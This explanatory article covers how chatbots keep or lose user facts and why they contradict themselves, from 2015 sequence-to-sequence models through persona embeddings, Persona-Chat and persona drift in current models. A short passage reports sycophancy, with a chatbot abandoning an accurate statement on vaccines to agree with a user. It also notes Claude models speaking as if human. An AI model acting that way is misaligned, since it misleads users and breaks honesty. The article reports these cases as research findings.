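# Memory and consistency in neural dialogue models: whether chatbots retain what users tell them and give stable answers

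## What does it mean for a chatbot to remember and to be consistent?

A neural dialogue model is a neural network that takes part in a conversation by writing text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and researchers have been training such networks on conversations since about 2015. Throughout that time, people have complained that chatbots fail to retain what users tell them and give different answers to the same question. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) listed these as separate faults in the chatbots of the day, which lacked a consistent personality and an explicit long-term memory.

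An invented case shows how the faults look to a user. On Monday a woman tells a chatbot that she has a peanut allergy and asks for help with a dinner on Sunday. She also asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the chatbot says four days. On Thursday she opens a new chat and asks for a noodle dish for the same dinner. The chatbot suggests noodles in peanut sauce. She asks about the rice again, and this time it says one day. A few messages later it draws up a timetable in which she cooks the rice on Friday and reheats it on Sunday.

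Suggesting the peanut sauce is a failure of recall. Maya's allergy is a user fact, meaning something a user has stated about their own life, preferences or plans. A chatbot recalls a user fact if its replies take the fact into account when it matters. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) gives nearly the same example, in which an allergy mentioned in one conversation should shape meal planning four conversations later without the user repeating it. This standard is demanding because a chatbot can have the allergy stored and still suggest the peanut sauce.

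The timetable is a self-contradiction, a statement by the chatbot that conflicts with something it said earlier. The one-day rule and the Friday cooking are incompatible, whatever the facts of Maya's life. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) calls the absence of such conflicts internal consistency. Its example of a conflict is a simulated patient who denies any drug allergy and later reports a severe reaction to penicillin.

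The two answers about rice show poor answer stability, the degree to which a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again. Maya, who has read both chats, may well call this a contradiction too. But a tester looks for self-contradictions by checking everything the chatbot has said, including remarks that no question prompted, and measures stability by repeating a question and comparing the answers. Kim and colleagues repeat the question inside a single conversation, where the model can copy its earlier answer. It can't do that if the question is repeated in a new chat.

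None of this vocabulary is standard. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that the research literature has no agreed definition of consistency and that some definitions contradict one another. They also distinguish between testing a model with the same input several times and testing it with reworded versions of the same question. A model could do well on identical inputs and badly on reworded ones. It could also do well on both while giving the same false answer every time.

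### How a chatbot produces a reply

Given a stretch of text, the model at the core of a chatbot computes only how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. The software around the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete.

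Random sampling alone can explain why Maya got different answers about her rice. Suppose the distribution gives a 70% probability to answers that mean four days and 30% to answers that mean one day. Two separate chats will then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so she has a 42% chance of getting two different answers even if neither chat malfunctions. Different wording or different text earlier in the chat also shifts the distribution.

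The probabilities come from the network's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network predicts its training text well. The usual measure of how well it predicts is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The weights normally stay fixed after training. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that all users share the same weights and that conversations can use them but not change them, so Maya's message on Monday left the network as it was.

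A chatbot can follow a conversation because the software sends the model the whole exchange again with each new message. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. When the user types "Orange", the program sends that word together with the opening "knock knock" and the model's own reply, "Who's there?". Without those earlier lines, the model couldn't continue the joke. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that developers may also write the model's earlier replies by hand. This matters for consistency because the model has no private record of what it said and receives its past statements only as text, like the rest of the input.

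A turn is one message, from the user or from the chatbot. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) instead counts a user's message and the reply to it as a single turn, so a ten-turn conversation by that count has twenty messages. A session is one continuous conversation, and opening a new chat starts a new session.

A system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not normally see, usually comes before the first message. Chatbot makers often use it to set a persona, meaning the facts, opinions and manner of speaking that they want the chatbot to keep to. Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers write personas of about five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Shanahan and colleagues stress that the opening text settles little about the character. It gives a brief description, which the conversation then adds to or overrides, and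 the model continues whatever character the whole text suggests.

The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once when it writes a reply. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the system prompt, every message, any attached documents and the reply all count towards it. The larger current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, which Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation outgrows the window, some chat products drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the original messages. Either way, the model can lose a detail from the beginning of a session while the session is still going on.

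Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. Whether that text stays in the conversation history for the next turn depends on the product. Anthropic's developer interface removes it on older Claude models and keeps it by default on Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models.

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) notes that the model has no built-in way to retain anything specific to a session after it ends. The company may still have a copy of the chat. OpenAI, for example, stores the responses it generates for developers for 30 days by default. But a stored chat won't help Maya on Thursday unless a program copies it into the text that the model reads.

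Let θ be the model's weights and C be everything in the context window. The model draws each reply from P(reply | C; θ). On Thursday, C contains the system prompt and Thursday's messages, and θ is the same as it was on Monday. A person with no allergy who typed the same words would therefore get the same distribution of replies. "Forgetting" is not quite the right word for this, because the Thursday chat never had the information.

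### The four places where a fact can be kept

If a reply depends only on the weights and on what the model has in front of it, a fact about Maya can influence Thursday's reply in only a few ways. It can be in the context window as text. It can be in the weights, if someone trains or edits the network after Monday. It can be in an internal state, the numbers the network computes while reading, if the software saves and reloads them. Or it can be in an external memory, where software stores notes or past messages outside the model and puts some of them back into the context window.

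| Place | How a fact gets there | How long it lasts | Correcting or deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The user or the software supplies it as text | Until the session ends, or until the software drops or summarises it | Easy within the session, by a further message |
| Weights | Further training or direct editing changes the network | Until someone changes the network again | Hard, and liable to disturb other knowledge |
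| Internal state carried over | The network computes it while reading | As long as the software stores and reloads it | Hard to inspect; simplest to discard whole |
| External memory | Software saves a note or the message itself | Until someone deletes it | Easy, since entries are usually readable text |

Surveys classify memory in slightly different ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recognises three forms (explicit units such as text, the weights, and hidden states), while *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats text in the context window and text in an outside store as different types. The second division suits chatbots better, because the end of a session erases the text in the window but not the text in the outside store. Zhang and colleagues also define memory as a persistent state that has been written and that the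 model can later read, and warn that text in the window does not become long-term memory by itself.

People most easily misjudge the network's internal state. Chat services keep some of the network's intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every turn. This cache adds nothing to what the chatbot remembers, although it can look like short-term memory. Kocakir and Ugurdag explain that, given the weights, its contents follow entirely from the tokens the model has processed. If the model never wrote a decision down as tokens, the cache holds no trace of it. A carried-over state matters only when the text that produced it is gone, because the state is then all that remains of that text, and some network designs make use of this.

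External memory works by retrieval, which means choosing which stored items to show the model with the current message. Often the software compares embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for texts and lie close together when the texts are similar. Anthropic's lesson for users describes the simplest version. The user states a preference on Tuesday, the chatbot writes a note, and on Thursday the software inserts the note before the first message. The model's own capacities are the same on both days. Natangelo objects to calling this memory, since the software only replays the notes into the prompt and the chatbot itself retains nothing. For Maya's purposes the objection hardly matters, as long as the right note turns up. But it shows where the system can fail, because somebody or something has to decide to write the note and then pick it out at the right moment.

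Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, find that memories are easiest to correct and delete when they are stored outside the model, and hardest when they are stored in its weights. They also argue that a long context window or a retrieval tool is not enough for memory, which also needs rules for what to store, when to update it and how to settle conflicts between old and new entries. For example, if Maya's doctor tells her in March that the allergy has gone, a store that says both that she has it and that she doesn't is worse than one that says neither.

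### Why the three properties come apart

A chatbot can contradict itself even with a perfect record of the conversation. When it gave Maya a timetable that had her cook the rice on Friday, its one-day rule was only a few messages up, well inside the context window. Earlier text changes how probable each continuation is but rules none out, and no step in generating a reply compares the new sentence with the old ones. Plenty of recipes recommend cooking rice ahead, and their influence can outweigh that of the earlier rule.

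Remembering what a user said can even cause a chatbot to contradict itself. In one of Natangelo's examples, a chatbot states that the evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism, the user replies that they think vaccines do, and the chatbot answers that the user may be right. This is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that remembers the user's opinions from session to session has more opinions to agree with.

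A chatbot can avoid every contradiction and still have no settled answer. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. Each answer it gives fits the previous ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never had one in mind and its answers only narrowed the set of candidates.

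Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a chatbot hosting the game from the visible conversation alone cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves the secret word open and that its answers follow a word fixed in advance. Suppose the board reads C-A-blank and the player guesses T. The rules require a yes if the word is "cat" and a no if it is "car". But the chatbot draws its reply from a distribution π(· | H, x) that depends only on the public conversation H and the new guess x, which are the same for either word. A single distribution cannot make both yes and no certain. To meet both conditions, the chatbot would have to write the word somewhere the player cannot see, such as hidden reasoning that the software keeps between turns.

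Kocakir and Ugurdag add that the player may have no way to tell whether the host has picked a number. In their game, Bulls-and-Cows, the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits (there are 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 27,216 of them) and scores each guess by how many digits are right and in the right place. A host who picks no number could instead, at every guess, draw a random number from those still compatible with all earlier scores and mark the guess against it. Its scores would never contradict each other, and its games would have exactly the same statistics as those of an honest host who drew a number at random.

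The same reasoning applies to questions about a chatbot's tastes. When a user asks for its favourite film, the model chooses a title as it writes the answer, unless training or the system prompt has already settled the matter. The title is then in the transcript, so the model will probably stick to it for the rest of the session. In a new chat the model chooses again, so it may be consistent within every session but give different answers across them.

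A persona can also avoid contradiction by answering "I'd rather not say" to everything. To avoid rewarding this, Kim and colleagues score internal consistency as the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of questions that get a substantive answer and the share of later answers that contradict nothing before them. A chatbot that answers one question in ten and never contradicts itself scores 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18. A model judge, meaning a language model that marks another model's answers, determines which answers are substantive and which are contradictory, so the score's accuracy depends on the judge's.

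A chatbot that remembers nothing can easily give stable answers. If it always chose the most probable token under identical conditions, it would tell Maya the same thing about rice each time she asked, but it would also suggest the peanut sauce each time. Once she has mentioned her allergy, the chatbot should change what it suggests she cook on Sunday, but not what it tells her about how long rice keeps. Novikova and colleagues accept that some inconsistency may simply be adaptation to a user's needs. Natangelo's rule is that a chatbot may revise a position if it openly states that it is doing so and gives a reason. That rule is sensible for facts and opinions, but someone must still decide, for each question, which things about the user should affect the answer.

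## Why did the first neural chatbots contradict themselves?

According to Gao and colleagues, three papers from 2015 introduced the first chatbots whose neural networks learned to converse entirely from examples. Earlier chatbots had mostly followed hand-written rules or looked up a stored reply. One of the three, *A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015), used the sequence-to-sequence model, a network that Vinyals, Le and Ilya Sutskever had presented in 2014 for translating English sentences into French. Vinyals and Le trained it to take a remark and produce the next one.

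The model has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the message one token at a time and updates a fixed-length list of numbers after each token. The final list is all the decoder receives about the message. The decoder writes the reply word by word, as current models do. During training, the decoder reads the real reply instead of its own guesses, and the training program adjusts the weights to make each real word more probable.

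Vinyals and Le trained their conversation model on 62 million sentences (923 million tokens) from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film subtitles, and held back another 26 million (395 million tokens) to evaluate it. The model learned to predict each sentence from the one before it. The subtitles don't show who is speaking, so Vinyals and Le assumed that each line came from a different character than the last, although they knew this was sometimes wrong. The model reached a perplexity of 17 on the held-back subtitles, compared with 28 for a conventional model that predicted each word from the few words before it.

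The model did well for a system with no hand-written rules. When a message said "my name is david" and then asked for the name, it answered correctly, and it did the same for John. This is limited evidence of memory, because the name and the question arrived in the same message. The model also answered correctly that a cat has a tail and can't fly, but it gave a spider three legs. Four people compared its answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular chatbot of the time. At least three of the four preferred the new model on 97 questions and CleverBot on 60.

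Vinyals and Le were more worried that their model gave inconsistent answers. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" and a doctor when asked "what do you do?" They concluded that the model had no consistent personality, and wrote that they had expected this from such a simple model and dataset.

A year later, *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) showed the same fault in a model trained on Twitter. The training set held about 25 million three-message snippets, with replies by 74,003 people. The model answered questions about itself as follows.

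| Subject | Questions | Answers, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Present home | Where do you live now? In which city? In which country? | Los Angeles; Madrid; England |
| Origins | Where were you born? Where are you from? Where did you grow up? | Canada; England; Texas |
| Age | How old are you? What's your age? | 16; 18 |
| Studies | What is your major? What did you study in college? | Psychology; English literature |

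The two ages, 16 and 18, contradict each other, but a few of the other answers could be true of one person, since someone born in Canada might have grown up in Texas and call England home. Li and colleagues chose the examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often the model contradicted itself.

An early chatbot that always chose the most likely next word gave the same answer when users repeated a question word for word, but its answer could change when they rephrased it.

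### How many speakers become one inconsistent speaker

Gao and colleagues trace the problem to a difference between conversation and translation. Acceptable translations of a sentence all mean roughly the same thing, but the correct answer to "how old are you?" depends on who is asked. A training set may contain "23", "27" and "40", each of them true of the person who wrote it. The model was trained on these replies without their authors' names, so it could learn how often people give each answer, but not which answers came from the same person. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2018 paper on personas, called the result "a model averaged over many different speakers".

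Training did not penalise contradictions. It minimised the sum of −log p(reply | message) over all the pairs of message and reply in the data. Each term scored a single reply, so no term compared the answer to "what is your job?" with the answer to "what do you do?". The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 55% of the people who were asked a question said "lawyer", the ideal model gives "lawyer" a probability of 55%. Vinyals and Le admitted that they were optimising "the wrong objective function", because people talk to exchange information over many turns, not to predict the next line.

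A formula makes the effect of the mixture easier to see. Let s stand for a speaker in the training data. Then

p(answer | question) = Σₛ p(s | question) × p(answer | s)

The first factor is the weight that speaker s receives, given the wording of the question. The second is how likely that speaker is to give the answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of this formula, in which s also covers the speaker's mood, beliefs and goals, to modern language models. The formula describes only the predictions of early chatbots, none of which contained a list of speakers.

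Suppose there are just two speakers, a lawyer and a doctor, and each always states their own job. If "what is your job?" turns up slightly more often in courtroom scenes, the model might give the lawyer a weight of 0.55 and the doctor 0.45 (these numbers are illustrative). The probability of "I'm a lawyer" is then 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.55, so a decoder that picks the likeliest reply outputs "I'm a lawyer". If "what do you do?" reverses the weights, the same decoder outputs "I'm a doctor". Each weight has changed by only 0.1, but the answer is completely different because the decoder picks the likeliest reply however small its lead.

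Li and colleagues describe the most likely reply as in effect a consensus of the people in the training data, which need not describe any one person. For example, "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?" because it is true of all men and most women, whereas "I'm pregnant" fits only a speaker who would also say that she is a woman. A different set of people may form the majority for each question. Li and colleagues also suspected that British users were over-represented in their data, which may be why England comes up twice in the table.

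When people answer a question in many different ways, no specific answer has a high probability, and a vague one can be the most likely. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) reported that the top-ranked replies of a model trained on 20 million pairs of subtitles were all generic. Even a version that Li and colleagues had adjusted to avoid dull replies answered "What company do you work for?" with "I work for a company." Vague replies like this can't contradict much, so they probably hid some of the inconsistency.

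### Why the conversation so far did not help

The chatbot's own earlier answers could have solved the lawyer's problem. Suppose the model has already said "I'm a lawyer", and that it can read this when the user asks "what do you do?". A doctor who always states their own job would never have said it, so the doctor's weight falls from 0.55 to zero and the model says "lawyer" again. The correction still works if speakers are less reliable. If each speaker names the other's job 5% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the lawyer a new weight of

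0.45 × 0.95 / (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.05) ≈ 0.94

The early models had little chance to learn consistency from their training data. The subtitle model learned from pairs of sentences. In the Twitter data, each snippet of a two-person exchange contains at most one earlier message by the person who is replying. Neither dataset had an example in which someone said they were a lawyer and had to give an answer consistent with that twenty messages later. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), a Stanford dissertation that includes the Twitter work, notes that the systems of the time usually dealt with one turn, or two at most.

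Li and colleagues thought the mixture of speakers was probably the main cause, and the formula shows that it is enough to produce the fault. But it wasn't the only cause, because their remedy of telling the model which speaker to imitate reduced the contradictions without ending them. Vinyals and Le also trained a model on chats from an IT helpdesk, where only support specialists gave advice. In three consecutive lines, this bot asked whether the user had a Windows machine, said the machine had Linux, and asked whether it was Windows XP or Windows 7. The user had already said Linux. A question about Windows was probably the most common next line in those chats, and the model didn't give the current conversation enough weight to override that.

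### What large models have fixed

Developers now train chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as an assistant.

Early chatbots could read only a short stretch of the conversation, and this is the cause that has most clearly gone. A current model can read everything it has said in a long conversation, though it doesn't always use that information well. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites research in which language models had strong short-term recall but had difficulty retaining information over longer contexts.

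Pretraining greatly enlarged the mixture of speakers, and post-training then largely hid it. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) describes pretrained models as capturing the "voices" of billions of users, and later training as freezing the model's identity to that of a "helpful agent". In the example above, this adds a third speaker, the assistant, with a weight of perhaps 0.98 under either wording. The lawyer and the doctor share the remaining 0.02, so neither can outweigh the assistant, however the wording divides it. According to Kang and colleagues, developers want similar replies to the same prompt and a single voice, so the model's personality comes to depend very little on the context.

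Rewording a question now makes less difference than it did in 2016. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 30 prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 replies to every version from each of 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between replies to the same wording and 0.781 between replies to the original and replies to a paraphrase. The drop is small, but similarity is a loose test of consistency, because contradictory answers such as "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" are also similar sentences.

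Chatbots still sometimes talk like the people whose writing they were trained on. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model learns to simulate in pretraining. They use this to explain why Claude wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both remarks conflict with the fact that these models are AI systems, which they will state when asked.

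Post-training may not hold the character in place very firmly either. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far the internal activity of three open models moved from its usual assistant pattern during conversations. The models stayed close to that pattern during coding and how-to questions, but moved away when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) similarly regard today's assistants as a blend of the voices in their pretraining text, and propose building the intended character into pretraining instead.

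Post-training settles what an assistant says about its job, but it leaves open many questions of taste, like the earlier one about a favourite film. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 52 personal questions, such as "what is your favourite flower?", ten times each in separate sessions. They scored stability as the sum of the squared shares of the different answers, the calculation that gave Maya's rice 0.58. Models with higher overall scores on the benchmark tended to have lower stability, which is surprising because stability counts towards the overall score. Eighteen models are too few to show that progress causes the decline, but there is no sign in these results that progress makes answers more stable. Random sampling also adds variation that a chatbot of 2015 could avoid by always choosing the most likely word.

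The training objective has changed the least since the first neural chatbots. Pretraining still rewards a model for predicting the next token in its training text and has no term for agreement between separate conversations. Post-training can score whole conversations but doesn't always do so. For example, Minder and colleagues post-trained their research models on 300,000 examples, all of them single-turn conversations.

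Kang and colleagues argue that some of the remaining inconsistency is not an error. A short description fits many people, so if a model imitates someone from a few stated traits, two separate runs will fill in the rest differently, and the results may conflict. They advise adding each new detail to the text the model reads before the next question.

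## Does giving a chatbot a fixed persona make it consistent?

A chatbot may contradict itself because it learned from the conversations of thousands of people. One remedy is to give it the persona of a single speaker. Researchers first gave the model a list of numbers representing one speaker, and later a short written profile. Today chatbot makers put the persona in the system prompt. A persona usually makes answers more consistent on the facts it covers. But human judges noticed only small gains in the early experiments, and larger models tend to follow the persona less closely as the conversation goes on.

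### A vector for each speaker

Li and colleagues, whose Twitter model had claimed to be both 16 and 18, gave each person in their data a speaker embedding, written vᵢ for person i. An ordinary decoder computes its next internal state from its previous state and the embedding of the latest word. Li and colleagues added the speaker as a third input:

new state = f(previous state, latest word, vᵢ)

Here f is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, whose weights control how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to let in. The network receives the same vᵢ at every step, so the speaker's identity affects each word of the reply.

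Training sets these vectors along with the network's other weights, adjusting them all to make each person's real replies more probable. People who reply in similar ways end up with similar vectors, which lets the model guess at things a person never said. For example, if two people both write like Britons but only one has said on Twitter that they live in the UK, the model will tend to answer that the other lives there too.

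The vector made real replies easier to predict, lowering perplexity by about 11%, from 47.2 to 42.2. Answers also became more specific. To the question "Where is your hometown?", the plain model answered Canada, while the model using the vectors of ten randomly chosen people gave answers such as Manchester, Liverpool and Texas.

Perplexity doesn't measure consistency, so Li and colleagues also ran a test with human judges. They wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. "England" and "London" agree, but "UK" and "Chicago" don't. They collected the speaker model's answers to each pair for 20 randomly chosen speakers, which made 480 pairs of answers, and five judges compared their consistency with that of the plain model's answers to the same questions. Excluding ties, the judges rated the speaker model more consistent,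 or somewhat more consistent, in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. They rated the speaker model clearly more consistent in 6.1% of cases and the plain model in 1.6%, so they saw no clear winner in more than 90% of cases.

Li and colleagues published their model's answers as two different speakers. One says he is from England, lives in London, studied business and is 18, however the question is worded. The other lives in Jakarta but comes from England, majored in business but studied psychology in college, and gives two different ages. They describe the model as a compromise between imitating one person and imitating people in general. The speaker's vector is only one of the decoder's inputs, and all speakers share the rest of the network. If somebody never mentioned their studies on Twitter, the vector reflects only what similar people said about theirs, so the model's answer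 to that question again mixes several speakers.

They also built a variant for the way people change how they talk depending on whom they are talking to. The speaker-addressee model combines the vectors of speaker i and listener j:

Vᵢⱼ = tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the model learns, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Vᵢⱼ then replaces vᵢ in the decoder. Li and colleagues trained this version on scripts from *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, with 13 main characters and 69,565 turns. Perplexity was 27.3 for the plain model, 25.4 with the speaker's vector and 25.0 with both the speaker's and the addressee's vectors. They found no significant difference between the last two. The model did learn to address people by name. When Emily asked "Do you love me?", it replied "Of course, I love you, Emily." This gives the model some knowledge of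 the user, but only for users in the training data, so it would have no vector for Maya.

### A written profile

A speaker embedding is hard to interpret, and nobody can edit it to change the character's job. Zhang and colleagues instead had crowdworkers write 1,155 personas in plain sentences. They then paired workers at random, gave each a persona to play, and told them to chat and get to know each other. The software sent workers an error if they copied lines from their persona into the chat. The dataset, Persona-Chat, has 10,907 conversations and 162,064 messages.

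Even so, a model might do well just by matching words between the profile and the reply. To test this, a second group of workers reworded every persona without reusing its main words. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry". Some of the new lines were looser, such as "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan" for "I like basketball".

The main model, a profile memory network, stores each line of the profile separately and looks up the relevant ones before it replies. It does this with attention, a calculation that gives every stored line a weight and then takes the weighted sum.

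1. The network turns the conversation so far into a vector q, and each profile line into a vector pᵢ.
2. It computes the similarity between q and each pᵢ.
3. It converts the similarities into positive weights sᵢ that add up to 1, with sᵢ = exp(sim(q, pᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)).
4. It adds the weighted lines to the conversation, so that q⁺ = q + Σ sᵢpᵢ.
5. It compares q⁺ with each candidate reply and picks the most similar one.

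Suppose someone asks about music, and the profile has one line about a favourite band and four about other things. If the band line has a similarity of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each (illustrative numbers), the band line gets a weight of about 0.33 and each of the others about 0.17. The relevant line counts about twice as much as any other, but most of what the network adds to q still comes from the irrelevant lines.

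In the main test, a model had to pick the real next message out of 20 candidates, so guessing would score 5%. The word-matching baseline in the table looks up the most similar message in the training data. The key-value version also uses similar conversations from the training data to make its choice.

| Model | No profile | Original profile | Reworded profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching baseline | 21.4% | 41.0% | 20.7% |
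| Profile memory network | 31.8% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| Key-value version | 34.9% | 51.1% | 35.1% |

With the original profiles, all three models improved by 16 to 20 percentage points. With the reworded profiles, the baseline and the key-value version did not improve, and the profile memory network improved by less than four points. Similarly, the perplexity of a network that wrote its own replies fell from 38.1 to 34.5 with the original profile but was 38.2 with the reworded one. Most of the benefit therefore came from words shared between the profile and the conversation, which is a weak basis for consistency because a user may ask about a fact in any words.

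Zhang and colleagues then had crowdworkers chat with the models and score their consistency from 1 to 5. The researchers gave "I have a dog" followed by "I have no pets" as an example of inconsistency. The key-value model scored 3.44 with a profile and 3.36 without one. The network that wrote its own replies scored 3.14 with a profile and 2.98 without one. Human partners scored 4.36. Each figure comes from 100 conversations, and the models' scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the key-value model's gain of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.19. The experiment can't distinguish either model's gain from zero. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that annotators scored models with profiles as more consistent.

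The profile made the character easier to recognise. When workers were asked which of two profiles belonged to their partner, they were right 81% of the time if the key-value model had its profile and 59% if it didn't. They also rated the model less engaging with a profile, at 3.50 against 3.88 without one.

Consistency probably improved so little for several reasons. The model without a profile had already learned from conversations in which every speaker kept to one character. Models trained on film subtitles or Twitter scored only about 2, so the training conversations helped much more than the profile did. The key-value model chose its replies from messages that workers had written while playing other characters, so a reply that answered a question well could bring in a fact from somebody else's profile. Training also still scored one reply at a time, as it had in 2015. Finally, a five-sentence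 profile covers very little of what a stranger might ask.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model its partner's profile, which is close to giving it a set of user facts, but this didn't help. The profile memory network picked the right message 29.9% of the time with the partner's original profile and 31.8% with no profile. They think this is because most of the workers talked mainly about themselves. If so, Persona-Chat was poor data for teaching a model to use what the other person had said.

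### The ConvAI2 contest

Persona-Chat became the basis of a contest at NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that 23 teams entered. The best systems trained on large collections of general text or online comments before training on Persona-Chat, which largely overcame the problem of reworded profiles. The entry from the company Hugging Face picked the right message out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, and did best on the reworded profiles too.

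People recognised one bot's persona 98% of the time, slightly more often than a human's (96%). But Dinan and colleagues often saw bots repeat their persona sentences almost word for word, which makes a character easy to identify without making it coherent. Even the best entries contradicted themselves within a few turns. One bot said it was a professional runner and then that it was "not very athletic". Another said it worked as a snowboard instructor and then that it worked for a food company.

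The contest gave its entrants little reason to fix this, because automatic scoring covered one reply at a time and the human judges rated how much they enjoyed the conversation. Dinan and colleagues suggested training models on sentence pairs labelled as contradictory or compatible, which other researchers were already collecting.

### Personas in the system prompt

A large language model can take on a persona without a special network, because the system prompt can describe the character. This takes very little work, and anybody can edit the text. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares eight models on the same tasks with and without a persona. The persona tended to improve the depth of expert content, but all eight models followed instructions less strictly. Whether the persona made them more consistent from turn to turn depended on the model.

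The main weakness of a prompted persona is drift, a gradual departure from the assigned character as the conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. The 100 prompts included instructions to play a character, remember certain facts or always reply in French. At each of eight rounds (one turn from each copy), they went back, replaced the last message with a test question such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had a short program score the answer. For the French prompt, the score was the probability that the answer was in French.

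In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2 70B, the model followed its prompt less closely as each conversation went on, and the drift was significant within the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Llama 2 also gradually began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen. A bot with a neutral prompt might start to gush, for example, because its partner was told to be joyful. The drift remained when Li, Liu and colleagues removed the partner's prompt, so that prompt was not the whole cause.

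In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had nine models hold long conversations on personal themes. The larger models drifted more, and assigning a persona did not reliably help. Both studies tested models that are now old, so the problem may have gone away since.

Giving a chatbot a fixed persona hasn't made it consistent. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The system prompt described the symptoms as either frequent or occasional. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, split evenly between the student and the friend. After every four turns, all four models rated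 the latest stretch on an 18-item scale of ADHD symptoms that psychologists use for adults, with a maximum score of 54.

Without any measures to prevent drift, the average score fell from 27.5 after the first four turns to 7.6 at the end. By then the student had lost most of the behaviour that the prompt described.

The size of the fall is uncertain. Each judgement covered only two messages from the student, and a real student who has already described losing her homework might well talk about something else. No human rated the conversations, and the same four models played the student and judged the result. Their judgements agreed closely, but the models may all make the same mistakes.

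### Does the prompt fade?

Li, Liu and colleagues proposed that the system prompt loses influence because the model attends to it less. Current chatbots run on transformers, networks that use attention at every step. To produce the next token, each attention unit spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. The prompt's share is

π(t) = α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt and αᵢ is the weight on token i when t tokens are in view. If the weight were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it after 1,000 tokens and 2.5% after 4,000, and the share would shrink a little with every token.

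The researchers saw a different pattern in a smaller Llama 2 model. The share of attention on the prompt stayed almost flat while the bot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. They suggest that the user's messages cause the drop because they bring in material unlike anything in the prompt, whereas the bot's own words stay close to it. They caution that the decline in attention and the drift happened together, which does not prove that one caused the other.

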